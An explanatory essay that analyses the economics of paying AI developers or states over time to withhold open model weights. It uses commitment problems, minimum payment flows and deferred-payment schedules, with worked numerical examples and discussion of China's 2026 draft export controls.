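# Paying AI Developers and States over Time Not to Release Model Weights

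## Releasing model weights and the offer of payment for restraint

In a payment for restraint, a government, coalition or fund (the payer) gives an AI developer or a state money or other benefits in return for not publishing the weights of a capable AI model. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. A large language model has billions or trillions of them, and together they determine how it responds to a question. Anyone who downloads the file of weights can therefore run the model, given the software and enough computing power, without repeating the enormous amount of computation needed to train it.

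Developers let the public use a model in one of two ways. The first is hosted access, in which the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users send requests through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), and receive only the model's answers. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten safeguards quickly or turn the model off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled two models worldwide in June 2026 after a US export control directive.

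In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, and anyone can download, run and modify them. People often call this "open source", but that overstates what is released. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that most such releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Control still depends on who has the weights. A developer can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but it can do little to enforce it against a stranger with a copy on a private machine.

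Open weights come with "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. If the developer takes down the original page, that removes only one copy of the file, and anyone who has another can post it again. Users can also strip out the model's built-in refusals by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new data that costs very little compared with the original training. The altered versions then spread too. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, according to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*.

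The largest of these files can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, which limits what a downloader can do with them. A senior engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publication therefore changes little, because most people lack the machines to do harm on a large scale. This is a fair point about hobbyists, but it is weaker for anyone who can rent servers, and it gets weaker with time because computing gets cheaper while the file stays the same.

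### Why one releaser is enough

Suppose five developers each have a model that could help an amateur break into a power company's network. Four keep their weights closed and the fifth publishes. The four have then given up whatever they would have gained from publishing, yet everyone can still get the capability. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because the group's protection is only as good as that of its least careful member. Özcan and colleagues describe the same situation, in which one AI company may judge a model too dangerous to publish and another may publish its equivalent after minimal evaluation.

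The fifth developer undoes the others' restraint only as far as its own model matches theirs. If its model is half a year behind, the other four are still withholding half a year's worth of capability. This gap, measured in months between the best closed model and the best available alternative, is usually called the capability lag. But for the capabilities that the fifth developer's model does have, its decision is the only one that matters, however small the company is.

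That makes holdouts unusually important. These are firms or states that could release a capable model and either have not agreed to hold back or may stop doing so. A government can pass laws for holdouts at home but has fewer ways to influence those abroad. Cheung and Wang note that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A January 2025 rule would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but not for published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect.

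Paying for restraint is appealing because it requires no jurisdiction over the holdout, only a sum that the holdout would rather have than publication. The idea is still almost entirely theoretical. Little has been written about buying restraint from AI developers in particular, and no contract of this kind appears to be in force. The payer would be paying the holdout not to use its release option, which is its continuing ability to publish weights it possesses. The holdout's release gain is whatever it would get from publishing now compared with keeping the model closed and unpaid. It has no reason to accept an offer below that gain.

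### The case for publishing

Restraint may not always be worth buying, because releasing model weights has benefits. On July 24, 2026, more than 200 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training one or paying top prices for every task, and that the resulting competition lowers costs among cloud providers, chipmakers and model developers. Customers can also keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and avoid depending on one supplier.

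The control that lets a developer stop misuse of a hosted model also lets the developer, or its government, cut off everyone else, as Anthropic's customers saw in June 2026. Chinese legal scholars cited by Cheung and Wang argue that only possession of the weights lets a state's ministries or army run a model offline, on classified data, without fear that a foreign company will withdraw it.

The letter's signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength to find and repair weaknesses first. They also argue that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, which intruders can breach too. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that become more valuable when models are cheap, which is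 a reason to read the letter as advocacy, though it does not make the arguments wrong. The defensive argument seems strongest where many people must repair many systems at once. It is weaker where a developer could give vetted defenders hosted access without releasing the weights, and weaker still for biological weapons, where a defence may take years to build. Özcan and colleagues found few studies on the economic benefits of open-weight models specifically and had to reason from older work on open-source software.

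The case for paying depends on how dangerous the model is. A payer might reasonably spend a great deal to keep the weights closed if the model would markedly help people build weapons. Paying to withhold an ordinary model would deprive users of a cheap product, and if developers of closed models contributed to the fund, the arrangement would look a lot like paying a competitor to stay out of the market.

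### Who can release, and what they gain

Any developer can release the weights of its own models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, whose businesses depend on not doing so. The holdouts that matter in late 2026 are the developers near the frontier that do release weights, mainly the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax. The others are Mistral in France and some American developers, of which Meta is the best known for its Llama models. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the preceding year, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

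Kimi K3 drew the most attention of any release in 2026. Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, launched the 2.8-trillion-parameter model as a hosted service on July 16 and uploaded the full weights on July 27, a day ahead of schedule. The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked it third in overall intelligence, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both closed models. Moonshot charged about a third of Fable 5's price for API access. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of a model this capable.

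Companies have commercial reasons to give away expensive models. Moonshot did so partly because it was short of computers. Within days of the launch it had stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity, and Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publication would let other organisations host K3 and spread it far beyond Moonshot's own servers. Open releases also attract attention. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that Chinese start-ups learned from DeepSeek's fame in 2025 how much an open release helps them find investors and staff. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu, said in an interview that Cheung and Wang quote that American customers will not trust a Chinese company's API, so the company would not get into that market without open weights.

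These gains vary by developer. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but held back Qwen 3 Max to sell through its API, and Chinese media described an argument inside the company in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who wanted the revenue. This is mildly encouraging for a payer, because a firm already divided over publishing has little to gain from release, and a small payment might persuade it not to. Moonshot, which was short of computing power and wanted more users, would presumably have asked for much more.

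The question would also have come up more than once. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported in late October that the company had launched a stronger Kimi and had deliberately limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks, a partial restraint that nobody outside the company is known to have paid for. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) records that Moonshot had published the weights of its new flagship by November 5. A payer who had paid Moonshot in July not to release K3's weights would have faced a new generation of leading models a little over three months later.

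### China's draft export controls

Moonshot published that second set of weights while China's government was consulting on rules for such exports. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026).

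The ministries drew the line in much the same place as the distinction between hosted access and published weights. A commerce ministry spokesperson, whom 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote for the state news agency, explained that the test is whether restricted technology itself moves abroad:

| How the technology reaches foreign users | Treatment in the October draft |
|---|---|
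| API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Installation of a restricted model on servers abroad | Inside the controls, with automatic licensing in lower-risk cases such as the company's own overseas cloud |
| Open-source release | Automatic licensing, with approval more or less on filing |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Exempt |

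The exemption in the last row exists because a release of weights cannot be undone, so an export licence for K3 would have had nothing left to control by October. The draft is permissive about future open releases. The spokesperson said that the great majority of AI technology would remain freely exportable, and the proposed prohibitions are narrower, covering such things as using AI to generate malicious code.

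The consultation closed on November 15, and news reports up to early December mention no final version. Since October 16, exporters have had to register the listed technologies before transferring or licensing them abroad, and this requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) cites a report by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release by October 22.

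The ministry that grants automatic licences could in principle stop granting them. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the proposal as showing that Beijing can stop the outflow, even though it is not doing so now. Webster had argued in August that the government could already stop any Chinese company from publishing, by legal means or otherwise, and that it must therefore have judged the risks of K3 and its predecessors acceptable. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that earlier in the year officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai possible limits on overseas access to the most advanced models.

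A payer could then negotiate with the state instead of the firm. An agreement with Beijing could cover every developer under its authority, whereas a contract with Moonshot leaves DeepSeek and Alibaba free to publish. But the state also gains from release, in ways other than subscription revenue. Cheung and Wang write that open weights bring Beijing help from the world's programmers to offset its shortage of computing power, a model that domestic chipmakers can optimise their hardware for, and influence in developing countries that adopt Chinese technology. A sum that would satisfy Moonshot's shareholders might therefore not interest Beijing at all. A payer could also end up paying for restraint it could have had for free, because Chinese scholars have proposed barring publication of any model that could help users make biological or chemical weapons, and the government might adopt that idea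 for its own reasons.

### The money and the weights

Suppose that on July 20, when K3 was in public use but its weights were still on Moonshot's servers, a payer had made the company a single payment not to release them, and Beijing had not objected. On July 21 Moonshot would have had both the money and the weights. Handing over the file would have left the original on its servers, and no inspector could have been certain that the company had deleted every copy. Moonshot would not have wanted to delete the weights anyway, because its hosted service runs on them.

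Once Moonshot has the money, the payment no longer gives it a reason to withhold the weights, because it keeps the money whether or not it publishes. The company then weighs only what it would gain from release against what it could still lose. The risk to its reputation would deter it somewhat, and so might the threat of a lawsuit, if a court in Beijing would enforce a foreign payer's contract, but neither would undo a release. Economists call this a commitment problem. The holdout makes a promise that it will later prefer to break, and the payer, who can foresee this, doubts the promise from the start and may decide not to pay at all. To overcome that doubt, the parties need an arrangement that keeps restraint worth more to the holdout than release on every later day when publication would still matter.

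## What restraint must be worth at every moment

Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when each party keeps it because it does better by keeping it than by breaking it, without a court or other outside power to compel it. *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) gives the general rule that a party stops if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. Present value is what future money is worth today. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $110 due in a year has a present value of $100.

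For a holdout, stopping means publishing. Four quantities decide whether it does so at a given time t:

- G(t) is its release gain, including anything it would earn commercially from the published model.
- V(t) is the present value of everything it still stands to receive for holding back.
- B(t) is what it could still get from the payer after releasing, for instance by selling its restraint over the next model.
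- P(t) is any penalty for releasing.

The holdout holds back only if

V(t) ≥ G(t) + B(t) − P(t).

The inequality must hold at every time t because publication is permanent. If V falls below the right-hand side for even a single week, the holder will release the weights, however generous the deal was earlier.

A lump sum paid at the start, like the one imagined for Moonshot, fails this test because the condition doesn't include money the holdout already has. However large the payment, V is zero once it arrives, while G is unchanged.

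Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, reached the same result for a country that buys off a potential invader. The one exception is a payment that itself makes the attack less profitable. They cite a legend in which the Romans gave Attila the Hun all their gold, which left the city hardly worth conquering. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a gift of computers. Moonshot published K3 partly because it could not serve all its customers, so extra servers would have reduced what it gained from publishing, but they would also have helped it train the next model.

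### The minimum flow

Suppose the payer instead pays continuously, at a rate of p dollars a year, and stops the moment the holdout publishes. Leave B and P at zero for now. The holdout can release today and collect G(t), or it can wait for a short interval Δ. If it waits, it earns pΔ and still has the release option, which is then worth G(t+Δ). It discounts that later gain at its discount rate r, so waiting is at least as good as releasing if

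pΔ + (1 − rΔ) × G(t+Δ) ≥ G(t).

If G is constant, this reduces to p ≥ rG, so the minimum flow is the interest on G. A holdout with an option worth $1 billion and a discount rate of 10 percent loses $100 million a year by not cashing it in, and the payer has to make up that loss for as long as the option lasts.

*Schelling on bargaining* (2005), a set of University of Helsinki lecture slides, covers the case where payments are made in separate periods. If a threatener would gain b by carrying out its threat, and a dollar due next period is worth δ dollars today, the slides give the lowest workable payment as (1 − δ)b per period. This is exact if the threatener forfeits the current payment by acting. If it can collect the payment and then act, it needs slightly more, (1 − δ)b/δ. The difference shrinks as periods get shorter, and both amounts approach a rate of rG.

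Release gains are rarely constant, because a model loses its appeal as better ones appear. If G decays at rate d, then G(t+Δ) is about (1 − dΔ) × G(t), and the condition becomes

p ≥ (r + d) × G(t).

The extra term is there because waiting now costs the holdout twice. It postpones the gain, and the gain is smaller when it comes.

In an example with invented figures, r is 10 percent, and G starts at $1 billion and halves every six months, which makes d 1.386 a year. The flow starts at (0.1 + 1.386) × $1 billion, or about $1.49 billion a year, and then halves every six months along with G.

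| Months from the start | Release gain | Minimum payment per month | Present value paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000m | $124m | $0 |
| 6 | $500m | $62m | $524m |
| 12 | $250m | $31m | $774m |
| 24 | $63m | $8m | $949m |

The stream of payments has a present value of $1 billion, the same as the lump sum that buys nothing, so it secures restraint only because of its timing.

Of the first month's $124 million, only about $8 million is interest. The rest compensates the holdout for the gain it loses as its model goes stale. Fast obsolescence therefore makes the early payments larger, so a modest retainer will not be enough for a model that will be obsolete within the year. If the gain never decayed, the payer would owe just $8 million a month, but would have to pay it forever, and the total present value would again be $1 billion.

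With $1 billion to spend, the payer cannot pay faster than this without V later falling below G. It can pay more slowly, and *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray 2002) showed that efficient agreements of this kind eventually reach the terms most favourable to the party that could renege.

### Paying more than the minimum

The holdout will ask for more than the minimum. In the Helsinki slides, any payment up to (1 − δ)v can be an equilibrium, where v is what the victim would pay to be rid of the threat. The threatener gets the higher price because both sides expect a single underpayment to end the arrangement.

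Schwarz and Sonin think that expectation would not hold if the payer can adjust its payments gradually. If the parties in the example above have agreed on $200 million for the first month, the payer can cut the rate to $199 million. Although the holdout has threatened to publish over any cut, it is still far better off waiting, so it does. The payer can keep cutting in this way until the rate reaches the minimum. In Schwarz and Sonin's model, the threatening party therefore ends up with exactly what it would have got by carrying out its threat at the start.

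That result is comforting for a payer, but it assumes that the payer knows G and that the threat is all or nothing. In practice, the payer would have to estimate G from the outside, and the holdout would have an incentive to exaggerate it. A payer that cut payments too far would learn of its mistake only after the weights were released, so a sensible one would pay somewhat more than its estimate required.

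A party can also carry out a threat in stages. Schwarz and Sonin tell the story of the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who had secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain and demanded money not to publish them. Publishing them all would have ruined d'Eon as well, so the court ignored the demands. D'Eon then printed a few hints and fragments, and the king paid. A developer could do something similar by publishing a smaller model from the same family, then a slightly larger one.

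*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) found that a threat earns nothing if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. By that reasoning, a company like ByteDance, which keeps its best models closed for its own reasons, could not charge for withholding them. Schwarz and Sonin found that even such a company could extract money if it could take small steps that each carried some risk of a full release.

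The payments may also raise the release gain. Moonshot could spend the money on computing power and train a model that was more tempting to release, and its next demand would be higher. Schwarz and Sonin show that such demands need not grow without limit. In one of their numerical illustrations, an attack is worth 1 to an aggressor that has received nothing, and tribute makes the aggressor stronger. The tribute rises over time but levels off at about 1.62. This result holds for parties that care only about expected money. If both are risk-averse, there may be no stream of payments that keeps the peace, because the weaker side would rather fight early than make ever larger payments.

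### The holdout's gain and the payer's harm

G measures only what the holdout would gain, not how much damage the weights could do. The gain and the potential damage can decline at very different rates. A model loses commercial value when a better one comes out, but it becomes less useful to someone who wants to make a pathogen only when vaccines, screening or other defences improve. If another developer publishes an equivalent model, both the gain and the harm from a further release collapse, so paying for restraint no longer achieves anything.

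Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a harm that falls as knowledge grows. In the model, a year of safety research at the ordinary pace cuts the monthly chance of catastrophe, at any later level of capability, to about 36 percent of what it would have been, or by half roughly every eight months. Gan chose the figures to fit a scenario, and they apply to AI development in general rather than to published weights, but harm from a release might fall in a similar way as defenders learn.

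In the opposite case, the harm lasts. Suppose a release would cost the payer $3 billion whenever it happened, and the holdout's gain is the same as in the table. Permanent restraint costs $1 billion and saves $3 billion. Six months of restraint costs $524 million and saves only about $146 million, because it only postpones the loss. For nearly 14 months, the payer spends more each month than that month's delay is worth to it, and the deal pays off only if it continues.

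By the end of the second year, the payer would be spending less than $8 million a month to prevent a $3 billion loss. The contract would by then look like payment for withholding an outdated model that no customer wanted, and an official looking for savings might well cancel it. The holdout could still gain $63 million by releasing the model.

### One model after another

The B term enters the condition as soon as there is a next model. Suppose Moonshot had taken money to withhold K3, published it anyway, and then finished its successor. The successor would have been a new danger, and a payer that had been willing to pay before would probably have been willing again. If Moonshot expected this, it would have expected the same later deals whether or not it kept its word over K3. Those deals would have added equally to both sides of the condition and cancelled out, so the payments for K3 alone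 would have had to outweigh the gain from releasing it.

The payer then has to price each generation separately, so the total cost depends on how many there are. In the example, each generation costs $1 billion in present value, so two a year cost about $2 billion a year. Faster decay of the older models doesn't reduce that figure, since it only concentrates the same total in fewer months. A short commercial life would presumably lower the initial gain as well, but Moonshot published K3's successor about a hundred days after K3, and a payer could not have counted on a payment for K3 to cover the successor too.

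If the payer will really refuse to deal again with a holdout that breaks its word, a holdout that publishes now loses its expected surplus from later deals, and today's condition relaxes by that amount. It loses only the surplus because it can still publish its later models and collect the release gain from each. If the later deals would have paid the bare minimum, the holdout loses nothing by being excluded.

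Suppose that each later deal would pay $200 million above the minimum, that a new generation arrives every six months, and that each time there is an even chance of no further deal. These expected surpluses are then worth about $181 million today, so the current deal needs to be worth only about $819 million. The payer saves nothing over the whole series, because it pays less today in exchange for promising to pay more than the minimum later.

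The threat to exclude a holdout from future deals is hard to make credible, because even after the holdout has published one model, both sides would gain from a deal over the next. A payer that deals with several developers has more reason to refuse, since the others are watching. The Helsinki slides make the general point that a negotiator with many future partners may turn down a profitable bargain so that those partners concede more readily. A payer facing only one developer or state has no other partners to influence by refusing.

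### The last payment

A deal with a known last payment may never start. Shavell and Spier studied a threat that can be carried out only once, just as a given set of weights can be published only once. In their model, neither side can commit to future actions, and the threatener would gain by acting. If the game has a fixed number of periods, the victim pays nothing and the threatener acts, but if it has no end date, a stream of payments can indefinitely keep the threatener from acting.

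The argument works backwards from the final period. In that period the holdout has no further payments to wait for, so it will publish whether or not it has just been paid. The payer can foresee this and doesn't pay. In the period before, the holdout knows that no payment is coming, so it will publish then too, and the payer again doesn't pay. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first, so the payer never pays.

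Paying the holdout after the last period instead of before it doesn't help, because the payer then has nothing more to gain from keeping its word. Some outside arrangement has to bind the payer, such as money already held by a third party. Even then, the payer can buy restraint only until the last payment, after which the holdout will publish if it still gains by doing so.

This problem is less serious for AI models than for most threats because G decays. A G of $1 billion that halves every six months falls to about $1 million after five years. At that point a small penalty, or ordinary concern for its reputation, could keep the holdout from publishing after the last payment. If so, the backward argument fails, because it starts from the assumption that the holdout will publish then. The worst time for payments to end is early, while G is still large, and a government budget or an electoral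 term may well end them then.

It also helps if nobody knows which payment will be the last, because the holdout then always has some chance of further money to lose by releasing the weights. But a payer that might stop paying at any time gives the holdout less reason to wait than a reliable one does.

### When the holdout expects to lose its option

So far the holdout has been able to publish whenever it likes. It may expect to lose that ability, for example because its government is preparing a ban. Let q be the rate at which it expects the option to disappear, and suppose the payments would stop once it did. Waiting now carries an extra risk of ending up with neither the release gain nor the money, and the minimum flow rises to

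p = (r + d + q) × G(t).

If the holdout in the example thinks there is an even chance of a ban within six months, q is 1.386 and the first month's payment rises from $124 million to about $239 million. A ban with a fixed date is even worse for the payer. If it takes effect at the end of month six, when G is $500 million, the payer needs to offer the whole $500 million on the last evening for one more night of restraint.

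The payer could avoid this by promising to keep paying after the ban, but it would then be paying a company not to do something the company could no longer do. Powell (2006) analysed the same problem between states in *War as a Commitment Problem*. A country that is strong for the moment will keep the peace if its weaker neighbour promises it enough. The neighbour will want to break that promise once it has grown stronger, and certainly will if the shift in power is large and fast enough. The strong country foresees this, so it uses its power while it can. *War as a Commitment Problem* traces preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over future bargaining power to this one mechanism. A developer that expects a ban is in the strong country's position, and publishing the weights is an unusually complete way to use its advantage before the ban removes it.

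China's draft export controls of October 2026 could have set off such a rush. The draft grants open releases automatic licences, and a developer might have hurried to release before the ministry tightened the rules. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights were public by October 22, six days after the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Moonshot then released its new flagship before the consultation closed.

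The timing is suggestive at most. Nothing public shows that either company hurried because of the rules, and Chinese developers had been publishing steadily for almost two years. Webster points out that observers have predicted a forced closure since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, and the releases kept coming. In July, President Xi Jinping had also called for the encouragement of open source, though he asked for "security and controllability" in the same speech. Developers who took his support for open source seriously had little reason to think that time was short. The registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax in October also covered overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). That looks more like preparing to publish for years than rushing to publish before a forced closure.

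A government that intends to ban releases would do better not to announce the ban months ahead. China's interim registration requirement left developers no unregulated gap to exploit.

### Gan's model of an agreement that runs out of time

In November 2026, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published the closest formal treatment of restraint over time between AI powers. Gan studies a pause in developing stronger models rather than the withholding of weights, but addresses the same question of whether restraint stays worthwhile at each date or only at the signing.

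Two countries agree to stop capability research for 36 months while they continue safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first and fades as the follower catches up. If the leader stands still and the follower cheats from the first day, the follower needs 12 months to draw level. Computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause, so the follower would catch up faster if it started cheating later. It would need 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months if it started after two.

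Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. A country that waits while the other advances gets 0.6. Monitoring produces findings at a rate of m per month. A country caught in time faces a restarted race and its payoff of 1.0. From this Gan derives two limits on m:

- To deter cheating, m must be at least 0.383 divided by the catch-up time in months. The number 0.383 is the logarithm of 2.2/1.5, the gain from successful cheating over the gain from cooperation, each measured against a race.
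- To keep both countries in the agreement, monitoring must cost no more than the 1.5 that each gains from cooperating. Each country pays 27m, so m can be at most 0.0556.

The limits meet when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, which happens at month 18.9. After that, deterring a cheat would cost more than the agreement is worth to either side, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. This date varies considerably with the assumptions.

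| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the model covers |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The countries are equals, and a 12-month secret advance is decisive | 12.4 |

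These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and fixed the follower's time to answer a cheating leader at 12 months. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, so cooperation is possible up to month 18.9 but not assured. Even the deterrence is modest, since the minimum level of monitoring would catch a cheat in time in only about 32 percent of cases.

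In the model, each country pays only for monitoring and neither pays the other to comply, so the model has no price for a holdout's restraint. It does include the gains that could fund such a payment. After monitoring costs, each country is 0.64 better off than in a race at the start of the pause, but only 0.04 better off at month 18. A payer funding its offers from these gains would have plenty at the start and almost nothing near the end.

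Gan's formulas also suggest that a payment could help when one side is ahead. If the leader would win 55 percent of control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. If the leader then paid the follower 0.06 at the end of the period for complying, the date would rise to about month 15. The effect of the payment is an extrapolation, since Gan does not model transfers, renewals or renegotiation.

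The model fits published weights less well on enforcement. Monitoring matters in Gan's game because a country can advance in secret, and catching it early lets the other country restart and recover its position. Everyone can see a release of weights within minutes, and no response can retrieve the file. A payer therefore gains little from faster detection and has to rely on what the holdout would lose by publishing.

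## Paying in stages and paying late

The minimum flow leaves the holdout indifferent between waiting and publishing at every moment, so a little bad luck could lead it to publish. Hardly any contracts pay continuously, though. A payer would more likely send money each quarter, or once at the end, so the holdout would usually have a pending payment to lose by publishing. Economists have studied such arrangements since the 1970s, mostly for jobs and pensions, and generally find that late pay keeps people honest better than early pay.

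### Pay that the recipient can lose

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how a government should pay officials who might take bribes. Suppose a bribe is worth b to an official, the government detects it with probability p, and an official who is caught is dismissed and loses a pension. The official stays honest if p times the pension is at least b, so the pension must be worth at least b/p. A $10,000 bribe with a one-in-five chance of detection requires a pension worth at least $50,000. The government can recover the cost by charging officials a fee to enter the job. This assumes that officials can afford the fee and trust the government to pay the pension. In the closely related theory of efficiency wages, employers pay above the market rate so that workers have something to lose. Johnsen and Marcus (2020) applied that theory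 to American police officers in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*.

For published weights, p is close to one, so the holdout's stake need be no larger than its gain from release. The stake must be larger if a developer can pass off a release as a theft. If the payer had only a 50% chance of proving who leaked the weights, it would have to double the stake.

Edward Lazear extended the idea to ordinary careers in 1979. Balan, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, describes Lazear's contracts as paying workers less than they produce when they are young and more than they produce when they are old. A worker who cheats risks losing the well-paid years. The theory would explain why wages often rise faster than productivity, and why firms had compulsory retirement, since workers paid more than they produce would otherwise stay too long. Its simplest version assumes that the firm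 never cheats, although it would profit by dismissing workers just as they became expensive.

Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, found a gap in this reasoning even when firms are honest. They treat the wages a firm has held back, plus interest, as a trust fund that the worker forfeits on dismissal. The fund is empty on the first day, so a new recruit whose total pay only matches what other jobs offer has nothing to lose and shirks until the fund is large enough. To prevent this, the firm must take a deposit from the recruit or promise a premium over the market wage from the start.

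The same difficulty is worse with a holdout, which is most tempted on the first day, when the model is newest. However late the money arrives, the present value of the payments on that day must cover what the holdout gives up by waiting. Deferral therefore can't make restraint cheaper, although it can increase what the holdout stands to lose later.

### Agreements that no court enforces

A country that can seize a foreign investor's output is harder to discipline than an employee. Thomas and Worrall (1990) studied this case in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*. By one count they cite, 76 developing countries forced 1,535 firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. In their model, the investor puts in money each period, and the host country either shares the output as agreed or takes all of it. No court can intervene.

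If the investor offers the same share every period and the host would rather seize the investment, the investor can cut its investment until there is too little to be worth seizing. Thomas and Worrall found that the investor can do better by postponing the host's share. As the postponed payments draw near, the host has more to lose by seizing, so the investor can safely invest more and there is more to divide. Under the contract that is best for the investor, the host receives nothing until just before investment reaches its highest level. The investor can't postpone payment forever, because once it owes too much it would rather abandon the country than pay.

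The result assumes that the relationship has no known end, that the investor never returns after a seizure, and that the host can't run the project alone. It also assumes that the host discounts the future at the same rate as the investor and cares little about when the money comes (the result still holds if the host is only mildly averse to risk).

Oil companies have done something similar. Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project at Cold Lake, Canada, in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme. It later resumed the project in six stages. An executive explained, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there."

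Imperial could begin with a small stage. Akerlof and Katz's employers can similarly put recruits in jobs with little scope for shirking until the recruits' trust funds have built up. A payer can't start small with a developer that has a finished model, because the developer already has the whole file.

Ray showed that terms drift in favour of the party tempted to leave in a very wide range of agreements, including loans and jobs as well as investment. In the proof, a payer that still has some future surplus can pay the other party slightly less today and more later. The later money gives that party a stronger reason to keep its word today, and both can use the extra trust to do something more productive. In an efficient agreement, the payer keeps making this exchange until it has no surplus left to promise. In Ray's employment example, the worker earns no surplus at first and works longer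 hours each period, then moves to permanent terms under which the worker receives all the surplus and the employer makes no profit.

Ray assumes that the payer must honour the current period's terms but may walk away before the next. His result also depends on the temptation to cheat, because two very patient parties could reach full efficiency without the terms changing over time. A party with all the bargaining power at the start skips the early period of low payments and begins on the permanent terms. A developer that knows how badly the payer wants its model kept closed might well insist on beginning there.

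### A year's delay, paid quarterly or at the end

The $1 billion example shows how much timing matters. Suppose the payer wants a one-year delay, after which the holdout may release a model then worth $250 million to it. As before, G halves every six months and the holdout discounts at 10 percent a year, compounded continuously.

If the payer sends money at the end of each quarter, the holdout compares publishing at the start of the quarter with waiting three months. Money it received at the start would grow by a factor of e^0.025, or about 1.0253, over the quarter. At the end, the payment and the remaining release gain together must match that amount:

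payment = 1.0253 × G at the start − G at the end.

| Quarter | Release gain at the start | That gain with a quarter's interest | Release gain at the end | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000m | $1,025m | $707m | $318m |
| 2 | $707m | $725m | $500m | $225m |
| 3 | $500m | $513m | $354m | $159m |
| 4 | $354m | $363m | $250m | $113m |

If the payer makes a single payment at the end of the year, the $1 billion would have grown to $1,105 million by then, and the holdout will still have a model worth $250 million. The payer therefore owes the difference, about $855 million.

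The quarterly payments total about $815 million, and a continuous flow would total about $804 million. All three schedules have a present value of $774 million to the holdout, because the schedules that pay later add only interest.

The payment schedules differ in how much the holdout would lose by breaking the agreement partway through. With the flow, it never loses anything by publishing. With quarterly payments under a contract that began in January, it would lose $318 million by publishing on March 31 but nothing by publishing on April 1, after the payment arrived. With the year-end payment, the loss grows throughout the year. After six months, waiting is worth about $1,051 million and publishing $500 million, so the holdout would lose about $551 million by publishing. By the last day, it would lose the full $855 million.

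This margin protects the payer against surprises. Suppose a rival withdraws its model after six months and the holdout's release gain doubles to $1 billion, then keeps halving every six months. A holdout receiving the flow publishes unless the payer notices and raises its offer at once. A holdout on quarterly payments has just received its second instalment. Its remaining payments and eventual release are worth about $738 million, less than the $1 billion from publishing now, so it publishes too. A holdout waiting for a year-end payment keeps waiting, because the payment and later release are worth about $1,289 million.

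The protection takes time to build up. If the payer underestimates G at the outset, the holdout will publish on the first day under any of these schedules.

### Impatience and what a payer learns by waiting

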